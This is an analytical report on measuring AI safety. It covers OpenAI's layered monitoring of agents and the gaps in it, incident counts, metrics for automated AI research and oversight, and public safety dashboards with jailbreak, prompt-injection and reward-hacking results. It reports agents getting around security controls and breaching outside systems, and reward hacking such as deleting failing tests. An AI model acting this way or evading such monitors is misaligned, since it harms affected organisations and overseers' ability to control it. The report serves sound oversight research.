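| Flagged by both monitors | 90 | 100 | 47% |

*All figures are invented.*

Using two monitors instead of one would reduce the number of alerts staff have to read to find one real problem from about 100 to just over two, but the system would miss ten problems instead of five.

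OpenAI's system follows this logic in four layers. The first uses activation probes, classifiers that need little compute to look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible and accepts the resulting false alarms. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs the case from the full history. For sensitive work, a final automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs before the system decides whether to alert a person.

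To check for problems that the probes miss, OpenAI also sends the next layer, an AI reviewer, a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. If the reviewer found three real problems in that sample, the company could estimate that the probes had missed about 60. But the method works poorly for rare events. If the probes missed 20 problems in a month, there would be a 36% chance that none of them fell into the sample. The estimate also leaves out problems that the AI reviewer overlooks.

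The most sensitive activity, including frontier reinforcement learning and internal Codex use, skips the probes and goes straight to the reviewer. The reviewer checks these agents at the end of each turn and whenever they summarise their earlier work to free up memory. Because turns can be long, OpenAI is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart.

### Counting incidents

Incident counts depend on how hard the company searches. Mediafax reports that OpenAI has notified dozens of outside organisations about agents that got around security controls or had other unwanted effects on their systems, and that it expects its review to take several months. OpenAI's count will probably rise as the review continues, even if the agents' behaviour improves. A company that never looked through its old records would report fewer incidents than OpenAI even if it had more.

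An incident count is more informative with a denominator, such as the 141,006 evaluation runs in which Anthropic found three breaches. A record of who discovered each incident can also help show whether monitoring is improving, which the total number of incidents can't. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on 16 July, and OpenAI says it did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If live monitors, rather than victims or later reviews, catch a growing share of known incidents, monitoring is probably improving.

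The date an incident occurred is also easy to confuse with the date it was discovered. The Medicare case occurred in June but was discovered in August, when OpenAI was tightening its controls, so its place on a chart depends on which date is used. A chart by date of occurrence will nearly always undercount incidents in the most recent months, because some haven't been discovered yet.

### Measuring automated research

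Developers also have reason to track AI R&D automation, the use of AI to do parts of the research and engineering that produce new AI systems. It could make AI progress too fast for safety researchers and governments to keep up with, and leave fewer people who understand what a company is building. It could also help, for example by producing better tools for checking AI systems' work.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes 14 metrics that track how much of the research AI does, how fast AI is progressing, and the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. The gap can widen even if a company does as much oversight as before, for example if agents produce ten times as many experiments and people still check the same number.

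The table lists the 11 metrics for which Chan and colleagues indicate how much effort a company would need.

| Metric | What it mainly tracks | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores on research and engineering tasks | Extent, pace | Low |
| Randomised trials comparing humans and AI | Extent, pace | High |
| Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | Extent, pace | Low |
| Number of human researchers | Extent, pace | Low |
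| How the company divides its computing power | Extent | Low |
| Capital's share of research spending | Extent | Low |
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | Extent, oversight | Low |
| How researchers spend their time | Extent, oversight | Low to medium |
| Lists of what AI systems are permitted to do | Extent, oversight | Low |
| Incidents in which AI subverts the research process | Oversight | Medium |
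| Reviews of how past defects escaped notice | Oversight | High |

Test scores are the easiest evidence to collect on how far AI has automated a company's research, and they can rise before the company hands over the work. But Chan and colleagues point out that current tests mostly cover software engineering and neglect other parts of research, such as generating and choosing ideas. A high score also does not guarantee that a model saves time in a real company, where work involves old code and meetings.

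A randomised trial can measure the time saved. The company assigns similar tasks at random to people with AI, people without it, or AI alone, and compares how long they take and how good the results are. Like a human uplift study, such a trial is slow and requires many tasks and a lot of staff time. Surveys take much less effort, but people can badly misjudge their own productivity. In a METR trial with the AI tools of early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster. Newer tools may well save time, but the trial is still a good reason not to rely on surveys alone.

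Capital's share of research spending is easy to calculate from a company's accounts but hard to interpret. A hypothetical developer that spends $8 billion on computing and $2 billion on researchers has a capital share of 80%. If it doubles its spending on computing and keeps the same staff, the share rises to 89%. The rise might mean that AI systems running on the new chips have taken over work from people, or it might mean that chips have become more expensive or that the company has started a bigger training run. The number of researchers is just as ambiguous, because a company can automate much of its work and keep hiring.

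One measure of the pace of progress is compute efficiency, or how much less computing power developers need to reach the same performance. If a method needed 100 units last year and a new one needs 25, efficiency has improved fourfold. But this figure doesn't show whether people or AI systems found the improvement.

Chan and colleagues also want companies to compare progress in safety and capabilities research. The simplest way is to use the same survey questions and tests for both. They suspect that safety research may be harder to speed up because its results are harder to measure, especially if AI systems hide their misbehaviour. A company-wide average would conceal the difference. If AI doubled the output of the capabilities teams but didn't help the safety teams, the company would look more productive while its safeguards fell behind.

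**Oversight.** Reviews of past defects come closest to measuring whether oversight works, and they take the most effort. For each defect found in its code and experiments, the company records who or what reviewed it and how long it went unnoticed. It reports the results by severity so that many trivial bugs don't obscure one serious failure. Like incident counts, these reviews include only defects that someone has found, so a low count in a given quarter may mean that the work was careful or that nobody looked for defects.

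The company could also use oversight red-teaming, which means instructing an AI system to subvert the research, for example by sabotaging an experiment, and seeing whether the usual checks catch it. The share of attempts caught is a key control indicator (KCI) that the company can measure without waiting for a real failure. But a system instructed to sabotage research may be clumsier than one that does so without being told to.

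A cheaper option is to use time-tracking software to record how many hours researchers spend checking AI's work. The hours can be misleading, because someone may spend an afternoon approving code without understanding it. The software also raises privacy concerns, and several of the other metrics are commercially sensitive. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that companies share some figures only with auditors or government officials, possibly as totals for the whole industry.

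No metric on the list is reliable enough by itself, so Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together. They would worry, for example, if a company used AI for more of its high-stakes decisions while also finding more defects in AI-generated work.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's own figures

Anthropic publishes the closest thing to a headline number, its R&D Automation Index, which grades the company's research work on a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the work as of August, up from less than 1% in February. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that AI at least "collaborates" on more than 90% of the work.

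Here, Claude "leads" a task if it completes most of it from start to finish after a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. So 26% is not the share of research that Claude does alone. It is much lower than the share of code that AI writes, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each put at 75% or more. The two shares can differ because a researcher may decide what to try, specify the experiment and interpret the results while a model writes nearly all of the code.

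The rise from under 1% to 26% is large enough that it very likely reflects some real change, but the size of that change is uncertain. Many tasks can cross the boundary between two categories at about the same time. If researchers who used to give Claude three instructions per task now give it one, that modest change could move a large amount of work from "collaborates" to "leads". Anthropic also used its own models to rate the tasks. Their ratings may overstate how much a model contributed, and if different versions rated the two months, some of the rise could come from the change of rater. Anthropic could check for both problems by having people rate a random sample of tasks from each month.

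OpenAI reports a wider set of figures on its own research, including how much individual contributors produce, how quickly the company runs experiments and how often agents succeed at tasks of different lengths. It announced in *Research acceleration* in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

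Its intervention rate gives context for that claim. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that a person had to step in on more than half of the tasks that were estimated at four to eight hours and that agents completed successfully. The figure excludes tasks the agents failed, so they must have completed fewer than half of all such tasks without help.

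A lower intervention rate can mean that agents need less help or that people have stopped checking what the agents do. Bodkin and colleagues call the rate the closest available proxy for whether staff understand the work, but note that it does not distinguish people who step in because they understand the code from people who just ask for another attempt when the output looks wrong.

### Is research getting faster?

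The share of work that AI leads does not show whether progress is speeding up, which is the danger that worries many people. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that AI was advancing "drastically faster", mainly because of its growing ability to build its successors. The technology writer Ramez Naam objects that a high level of automation does not prove that progress is faster. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he reads OpenAI's results on its real research tasks as flat.

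Simple arithmetic supports his distinction. Suppose AI instantly does the work that used to take 26% of the hours in a research project, while everything else takes as long as before. The project then takes 74% of the original time, which makes it about 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, AI would have to do the work that used to take 50% of the hours. The real effect could be smaller, because people spend time supervising AI and experiments have to wait for computing power. It could also be larger, because AI systems can run many experiments that people would never have had time for.

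A "sustained 2x" test directly measures whether AI progress has run at twice its earlier pace for a long period. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used such a test for its higher threshold on AI research. A model would reach the threshold if it could cause two years of progress, at the average pace from 2018 to 2024, in a single year. The policy measured progress in effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips. Because this progress compounds, two years' worth is much more than twice one year's gain. If effective computing power normally grew tenfold in a year (an invented figure), the test would require hundredfold growth.

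The test measures the danger more directly than a share of tasks does, but a company that waits for a full year of data will learn of the acceleration after it has happened, so it has to rely on projections. Progress can also speed up without automated research, because investors put more money into chips. To attribute a doubling to AI, a company would need other evidence, such as randomised trials or a record of which improvements its models found.

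### What value would trigger a limit?

In October 2026 Bodkin and colleagues criticised Anthropic and OpenAI for publishing metrics on automated research without proposing what values would trigger a limit. Anthropic has not said whether it would do anything differently if Claude led 50% or 90% of its work, and OpenAI has not set a minimum acceptable intervention rate. Bodkin and colleagues make the same criticism of Chan and colleagues' metrics. Both companies' safety frameworks have thresholds for AI research, but these describe what a model can do and are not tied to the published metrics.

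There may be no sensible threshold for automated AI research. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers, 14 of whom ranked such automation as a serious or primary risk. Some respondents were sceptical that anyone could define a useful red line for it. One argued that the more concrete the line, the less it would relate to the danger. For example, a company could stay below a limit on the share of AI-led work by reclassifying tasks.

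Bodkin and colleagues propose to base the limit on people's understanding. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose an important piece of research, such as a change to how the company trains its models, and question the people responsible for it, as in an oral thesis defence. Nobody may use AI to answer. The team must show a deep understanding of the design, how the implementation behaves and the process that produced it, as well as good familiarity with the findings and their analysis. It does not have to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour, since nobody in the industry can do that well. No one person has to know everything, as long as somebody on the team understands each key aspect.

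If the team fails, it must stop developing that piece of work, and the company must hold back any release that depends on it until the team fixes the problem. The team can appeal. After repeated failures, the company would suspend the unit's authority to release anything, withdraw the affected releases and add safeguards.

There is reasonably good evidence of the underlying problem. Bodkin and colleagues analysed leading open-source AI projects and found that the amount of code was growing while human reviewers made fewer comments per line. They also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which programmers who used AI to learn a new software library understood it less well and were not significantly more efficient on average. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that he barely looks at raw code any more. However, frontier companies may differ from open-source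 projects, and reviewers might be commenting less partly because the code is better.

There is less evidence for the remedy. Bodkin and colleagues rely on a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for a decision checked an automated system's work more carefully. Researchers might respond to audits the same way, or they might prepare for the interview and then go back to approving code without reading it. People can also understand a plan thoroughly without seeing that it is dangerous.

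Auditing a sample takes less work than auditing every project, and it is good at finding widespread problems. If a company's staff did not understand 20% of their projects, auditing ten projects at random would have an 89% chance of finding at least one of these. If the share were 2%, the chance would be only 18%. The auditors would choose important projects rather than random ones, which makes sense for safety but means that the failure rate would not be representative of the company's research as a whole.

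Comprehension audits would at least spare a company from deciding how much automation is too much. A team would be judged on whether its members understood the results, even if AI led 90% of the work or people did most of it by hand.

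## What do public safety dashboards show?

Public safety dashboards mostly show how AI models score on automated tests. Anyone can use them to compare models, but the scores don't measure how often a model causes harm in everyday use. The two main examples are OpenAI's Safety Evaluations Hub, launched in May 2025, and the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Neither reports how much of a model's activity its developer monitors or how quickly staff can stop a runaway agent.

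### Four groups of tests

OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025) has four groups of tests, all of them on text.

| Group | What the model faces | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Disallowed content | Requests that break OpenAI's policies, and harmless requests | Safe answers; willingness to help |
| Jailbreaks | Harmful requests written to get past the model's training | Resistance to the tricks |
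| Hallucinations | Factual questions with short answers | Correct answers; invented answers |
| Instruction hierarchy | Conflicting instructions from different sources | Obedience to the source with the highest priority |

OpenAI scores the disallowed-content tests with an autograder, an AI model that checks each answer against the company's policy. One score, "not_unsafe", is the share of answers that don't break the policy. The other, "not_overrefuse", is the share of harmless requests that the model complies with. A model should refuse to help someone poison a neighbour's dog, for example, but it should explain which foods are poisonous to dogs. An autograder can make mistakes on either measure, so both scores are estimates.

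The two scores need to be read together, because a model that refused every request would have a perfect not_unsafe score and be useless. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 of every million requests are harmful, and an update raises not_unsafe from 95% to 99% but lowers not_overrefuse from 90% to 70%. Per million requests, the model would then give 10 unsafe answers instead of 50, but refuse about 300,000 harmless requests instead of 100,000. Preventing those 40 unsafe answers might justify the extra refusals if the answers were about nerve agents, but not if they were rude jokes.

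OpenAI has since moved away from a strict choice between complying and refusing. It trained GPT-5 to give "safe completions", which can include partial help, and compared the model with an older one on both safety and average helpfulness. A helpfulness score can distinguish a useful partial answer from a bare refusal.

The meaning of a score also depends on what it counts. In simulated conversations about mental health, OpenAI's not_unsafe score is the share of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's policy. If the score were 99% and violations occurred at random, about 10% of conversations with ten model messages would contain at least one violation.

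The jailbreak group combines prompts from human testers with StrongReject, an academic benchmark of common techniques. On StrongReject, OpenAI counts only the 10% of techniques that work best against each prompt. If a model resisted 27 of 30 techniques and gave in completely to the other three, it would score 0% for that prompt, compared with 90% if all 30 were averaged. This strict scoring is sensible because an attacker needs only one technique that works.

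The hallucination group has two scores because a model can decline to answer. Suppose one model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and declines the rest, while another gets 65 right and 35 wrong. The second model is more accurate, but it gives more than three times as many false answers. OpenAI ran these tests without web browsing and expected browsing to improve some of the results.

In the instruction-hierarchy group, system messages outrank app developers' messages, which outrank users' messages. The tutorial *OpenAI Safety Evaluations Hub* describes a test in which the model plays a maths tutor who must not give away the solution, and the user tries to trick it into doing so. eWeek reported early scores from 0.15 to 0.77 for conflicts between developers and users. At the lowest score, the model followed the user's instructions 85% of the time.

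### What OpenAI reports elsewhere

OpenAI describes the hub as a "subset" of its safety evaluations and refers readers to its system cards and Preparedness Framework assessments for a fuller account. Those documents cover the most severe risks it tracks, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. The hub's four groups of evaluations don't test how an agent behaves over hours of work with tools either. A model could do well on all of them and still break into another company's systems, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

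OpenAI's hub opened with results for models such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5, according to Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*. OpenAI set no schedule for updates. It later added a set of tests called Production Benchmarks. In October 2025, it still listed the hub among its safety measures in *Keeping users safe in the age of AI*.

OpenAI reports results for the GPT-6 models in system cards, which it collects on a separate page, *Deployment safety*. The page lists reports on individual models, so readers have to open several documents to compare models. It includes an update to the GPT-6 Luna card from 29 October 2026.

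Older reports can also become harder to find. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to web pages, recorded that OpenAI removed several system cards from the visible list on its safety page and added a "Load more" button. This is a minor change if the cards remain behind the button, but a public record is most useful when old results are easy to find.

Even when old results stay visible, the models they describe may have changed. OpenAI published a comparison of the 15 August and 3 October 2025 versions of GPT-5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. A score for "GPT-5 Instant" is therefore ambiguous without a date. When OpenAI compares a new model with older ones, it uses recent versions of the older models, whose scores may differ slightly from those it first published. This fairly compares models that people can use now, but it doesn't show exactly how much a new model improves on its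 predecessor as first released.

### No failures in 300 prompts

A model with a perfect safety score can still fail. Suppose a developer gives a model 300 harmful prompts and it handles all of them safely. If the model's true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So the developer can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. At a 1% failure rate, a million similar requests would produce about 10,000 failures.

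When a test produces no failures, the highest failure rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence is about three divided by the number of prompts.

| Prompts with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in a million similar requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

*All test results are invented.*

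The calculation assumes that the prompts are a random sample of the requests the developer cares about and that each is a separate test. Running the same 300 prompts ten times would be less informative than running 3,000 different ones, because the model might handle those 300 safely every time and still fail on a kind of request that nobody included.

Small differences between models can also be due to chance. One model might fail none of the 300 prompts while another fails three. If two equally safe models produced three failures between them, all three would come from the same model about a quarter of the time. A dashboard that ranked models on such a difference would give readers too much confidence in the order.

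### How test prompts differ from real requests

The rate of 10,000 failures per million in the example applies to requests like the test prompts. Most people ask a chatbot for things like recipes and help with emails, so a million ordinary requests would contain far fewer attempts to get dangerous help.

Developers also choose unusually hard prompts. OpenAI's older tests of disallowed content were nearly saturated, so it built the Production Benchmarks around cases its existing models did not yet handle ideally. OpenAI warns that the error rates on these benchmarks are "not representative of average production traffic." A published score may therefore drop only because the developer switched to a harder test.

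Choosing prompts this way can also make a new model look better than it is. Suppose a model fails each of 1,000 borderline prompts half the time, and testers keep the 500 it fails on the first run. On a second run, the same model would fail only about 250 of them. A new model that also failed 250 would seem to have halved the failures, even though it was no better. The developer can avoid this mistake by running both models on the finished test.

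OpenAI tests its models without the filters and other safeguards used in its products. This helps judge whether the model itself behaves safely, but users of the complete product may see fewer unsafe answers than the test scores suggest.

Developers can estimate how often a new model will fail in practice by testing it on a sample of real conversations. OpenAI piloted this method before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, using de-identified conversations with an earlier model. Its GPT-5.6 system card includes a section on forecasting changes in disallowed content by simulating a model's deployment.

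A sample of real conversations, like OpenAI's random checks on its monitors, can easily miss the rarest and most dangerous cases. Developers therefore need difficult prompts to test for rare dangers and representative prompts to measure everyday failures. A single average of the two results would be hard to interpret.

The gap between tests and real use probably widens as models become agents. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure that results are informative beyond the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that testing whole systems or groups of agents introduces more sources of variation than testing one model.

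### Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker

Developers' own scores are hard to compare because companies use different prompts, graders and settings. For example, readers cannot tell which company's model is safer by comparing OpenAI's not_unsafe score with xAI's rate of compliance with harmful requests. An outside organisation can run the same test on both companies' models.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. The benchmarks cover both catastrophic risks, such as chemical and biological weapons and loss of control, and more general ones, such as bias and weak data protection. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private, but it publishes a changelog and gives the measurement date for each chart.

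One of the benchmarks measures reward hacking, which means cheating to get a good result without doing the task as intended. For example, a coding agent might delete a failing test instead of fixing the bug. The table shows the results for three models that Gray Swan added in November 2026.

| Model | Jailbreak succeeds in one attempt, chemical | Jailbreak succeeds in one attempt, biological | Runs with reward hacking |
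|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

Gray Swan (2026) reported in its launch announcement that five OpenAI and Anthropic models were among those with the lowest reward-hacking rates, all between 0.7% and 9.5%. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon was also in that range, at 8.0%. By contrast, xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

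Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance, but whether 0.8% is really better than 1.1% depends on how many times each model attempted the tasks. The rate is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model with a rate of 4% might cheat occasionally in all of them, or every time in one and never in the other 24. The second pattern would be easier to fix but much more dangerous for anyone who used the model for that kind of task.

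Developers rank differently on different hazards, so a single safety score for each developer would hide the differences. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash did badly on reward hacking, but the company's Gemini 4 Argon had the best result on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page. Attackers compromised Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, compared with 94.3% for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

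Attack success rates also depend on the number of attempts counted. If each attack had an independent and equal chance of success, a 94.3% chance within 15 attacks would mean about 17% per attack. The prompt-injection results therefore look worse than they would if Gray Swan reported them per attempt, as it does for chemical and biological misuse. The safeguards against that misuse also weaken under sustained pressure, so they may offer little protection against a persistent attacker even if a single attempt rarely succeeds.

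Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people try to break models, and it uses their techniques in its benchmarks. In a November 2026 challenge, 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded in 2.8% of them. Sampling error is tiny with so many attempts, but it is less certain whether people competing for prizes behave like criminals, who may have more time and a specific goal. About three-quarters of the participants never broke a model, so the average participant is also a poor guide to what a skilled attacker can do.

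### Who pays for outside dashboards?

Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations independently, has full editorial control and follows a published policy on conflicts of interest. It also runs private evaluations for AI laboratories, so companies it ranks may be its customers. NVIDIA, whose models appear on the tracker, helped develop 12 of the 17 benchmarks.

Gray Swan is also connected to OpenAI through Zico Kolter, its co-founder and chief scientist, who joined OpenAI's board and safety committee in August 2024, as Bajwa reported in *OpenAI nomme Zico Kolter, professeur d'IA chevronné, au conseil d'administration*. An OpenAI model now has one of the lowest reward-hacking rates on the tracker. This doesn't show that Gray Swan favoured OpenAI, and Gray Swan published a very poor result for an NVIDIA model despite its partnership with NVIDIA. But readers should know about these ties,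 especially because they cannot inspect the private test questions.

The nonprofit Center for AI Safety also runs a public dashboard. Its head, Dan Hendrycks, advises xAI for $1 a year and the data company Scale AI for $12 a year, according to Observer's *Meet the Researcher Elon Musk Pays $1 a Year to Safeguard A.I.* (2025). An adviser can have loyalties and access even when the pay is trivial.

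Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, discloses its funding in more detail. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. Transluce had carried out no paid evaluations. These figures show how much it would lose by upsetting either company's staff, though they don't prove that it is impartial.

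Concordia AI, another outside group, runs a monitoring platform that follows models from 15 developers and issued its first report for the third quarter of 2025, according to *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four leading models. Non-specialists may find a dollar cost easier to interpret than a success rate, although the cost can fall quickly if someone shares a working jailbreak.

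### What developers keep private

Outsiders with only public access to a model can't see how its developer trained it or what went wrong inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some safety information is too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish. The company's alternative is to give a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments.

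*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly argues for giving auditors access to confidential information, partly because much of it takes expertise to interpret. The public then receives a reasoned conclusion and has to trust the auditors who reached it, whereas a dashboard shows the public the scores but not the evidence that the developer left out.

Developers can still publish useful material besides test scores. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which gives companies letter grades, praises Anthropic for publishing its models' behaviour specifications and system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). Readers can use these to check whether a model behaves as its developer intended, which they could not do with a score alone.

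### Do public scores make models safer?

The best argument for public dashboards is that they make it harder for a developer to ignore a poor result. Kolter hopes the Frontier Hazard Tracker will start a "race to the top". He also points out that a company running an open-weight model on its own computers needs to know how the model behaves by default. The company can use the scores to choose a safer model or add protection before customers use the model.

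Comparing models over time could be just as valuable. If a developer calls a new model its safest yet but the model does worse than earlier ones on an unchanged test, readers can ask why. For this to work, someone has to test old and new models under the same conditions and keep the results available. The tracker is too new to show whether such comparisons change what developers do.

The main argument against relying on a developer's own dashboard is that the developer can publish selectively. Engadget noted at the hub's launch that OpenAI both runs the tests and chooses which results to share. Suppose a new model is exactly as safe as its predecessor and the developer runs 20 tests. Chance alone might make the new model look better on about ten of them. If the developer published only those ten, every chart would show an improvement, even though every number was accurate. There is no evidence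 that OpenAI did this, but a reader of the hub could not rule it out. A developer could address the problem by announcing its tests before it has the results and then publishing every result.

Keeping the questions private does not fully prevent developers from training for the test, because a developer that knows the tracker measures reward hacking can train its models on similar tasks. This would be good if the models learned not to cheat in general. But if they learned to avoid only the kinds of cheating that appear in tests, their scores would overstate how much their behavior had improved.

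A public score also puts little pressure on a developer if no decision depends on it. OpenAI says the hub's evaluations are one part of its release decisions, but the hub gives no score at which the company would delay a release. Readers can see that one model has a not_unsafe score of 0.96 and another 0.98, but not whether OpenAI considers either good enough. With xAI's former limit on dishonesty, readers at least knew which result was supposed to stop a release.

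## What do ratings such as "low", "high" and "critical" mean?

A rating such as "low" or "high" is a judgement about a whole body of evidence, and its meaning depends on the company that uses it. OpenAI uses "High" to describe what a model could help someone do if it had no safeguards, while Anthropic uses "low" to describe the risk that remains after it has added safeguards, so the same model could receive both ratings. Developers rarely attach a number to either rating, and people interpret such words very differently.

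### How a rating is made

A developer first writes a description of each level. Its staff then test the model, consult experts and compare the evidence with the descriptions. An internal group recommends a rating, and an executive or committee decides.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different departments, makes recommendations under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, and senior management makes the final decision. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. At other companies, it is often unclear who decides. The median company in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 0% for having an executive dedicated to risk.

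Test scores rarely determine a rating by themselves. In July 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether its new model, Claude Opus 5, had reached CB-2, the company's threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons. The model's *System Card* (2026) sets out the evidence. One test asked the model to work out why some RNA sequences scored better than others and to design new ones. Its average result beat at least three-quarters of the 57 human specialists who had taken the same test. Overall, its scores on automated biology tests were similar to, and sometimes slightly better than, those of Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model that Anthropic had rated below CB-2.

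In a longer test, Anthropic gave each model 24 hours and a $10,000 budget to design 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle protein but not to a nearly identical related protein. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs in one attempt and none in another, because it repeatedly got stuck checking its own work. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 was the weaker model for this purpose and had not reached CB-2.

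It makes sense to give the longer job more weight, since developing a weapon would be more like that job than like a two-hour test. But the evidence is thin, with only one run of Mythos 5 and two of an early version of Opus 5. Anthropic held no uplift trials or expert red-teaming for Opus 5, reasoning that the model did not go beyond Mythos 5, so Opus 5's rating depends partly on the rating of Mythos 5.

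Staff opinion mattered even more in the rating for AI research. Opus 5 passed Anthropic's highest human benchmarks on all but two of its automated research tasks, so Anthropic could no longer use these tasks to rule out a dangerous level of ability. Anthropic rated the model below the threshold mainly because its staff had used it in their daily work and did not think it was close to replacing them.

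### The main scales

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) introduced a scorecard with four levels: low, medium, high and critical. OpenAI rated each model on cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and autonomy, before and after adding safeguards. It would release a model only if every rating after safeguards was medium or lower. According to METR, OpenAI rated o1-preview medium for biological threats because the model could help experts plan how to produce a known biological threat.

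In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the two lower levels. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the remaining two as thresholds tied to specific commitments. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and it needs safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability could create new routes to severe harm, and it needs safeguards even during development.

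At OpenAI, the same rating can have different consequences in different risk areas. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new version, notes that a High rating in biology calls for security controls and safeguards against misuse, while one in AI self-improvement calls only for security controls.

The shorter scale is easier to act on but gives readers less information. With four levels, they could see a model move from low to medium before it became dangerous enough to need special treatment. Another commentary, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, describes the removal of the lower levels as a loss for this reason. A model just below High now gets the same result as one far below it.

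Google DeepMind uses critical capability levels instead of ratings such as "low" and "high". Each level is the minimum set of capabilities with which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known types and CB-2 for novel ones. Microsoft still uses a four-level scale. The table compares the companies' descriptions of their levels for these weapons, which come from METR's December 2025 collection for all except Anthropic.

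| Level | Who the model helps | What it helps them do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic technical background | Create a known threat |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model can do the work itself | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the engineering of one without people |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Groups with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm on a severe scale |
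| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Make or obtain and use a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team that lacks a world-leading specialist | Develop and use a novel weapon with catastrophic potential |
| Microsoft, High | Experts, or people with a science education | Develop a new threat (experts) or a known one (others) |
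| Microsoft, Critical | Experts, or people with little skill | Develop a highly dangerous new threat (experts) or a known one (others) |

OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CB-1 describe almost the same danger, but "high" at one company does not always match "high" at another. For example, a model that gave experts meaningful help with a new threat would be high on Microsoft's scale. On OpenAI's scale, that help would not count towards High, which covers help to novices, and would count towards Critical only if the threat was highly dangerous.

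The companies also measure help against different baselines. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. Under both baselines, dangerous help counts even if a competitor's model already provides it. Meta asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so a model could fall below Meta's threshold because a rival had released an equally dangerous one. SaferAI's researchers warn that judging risk relative to competitors could lower standards across the industry.

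The wording of the definitions also leaves room for judgement. Experts may disagree about whether help is "meaningful" or harm is "severe", even when they agree on every test result. SaferAI criticised terms like these for having no measurable conditions, and all 12 companies it assessed scored below 25% on defining the risk they would tolerate. OpenAI warns in its newer framework that its two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently.

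Definitions also change over time. Anthropic revised CB-2 between its risk reports of February and August 2026. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a blogger's review of the August report, the new version covers only whether a model can stand in for scarce human experts, and leaves out other ways it might help people develop a novel weapon. Results of "below CB-2" from before and after the revision are therefore not strictly comparable.

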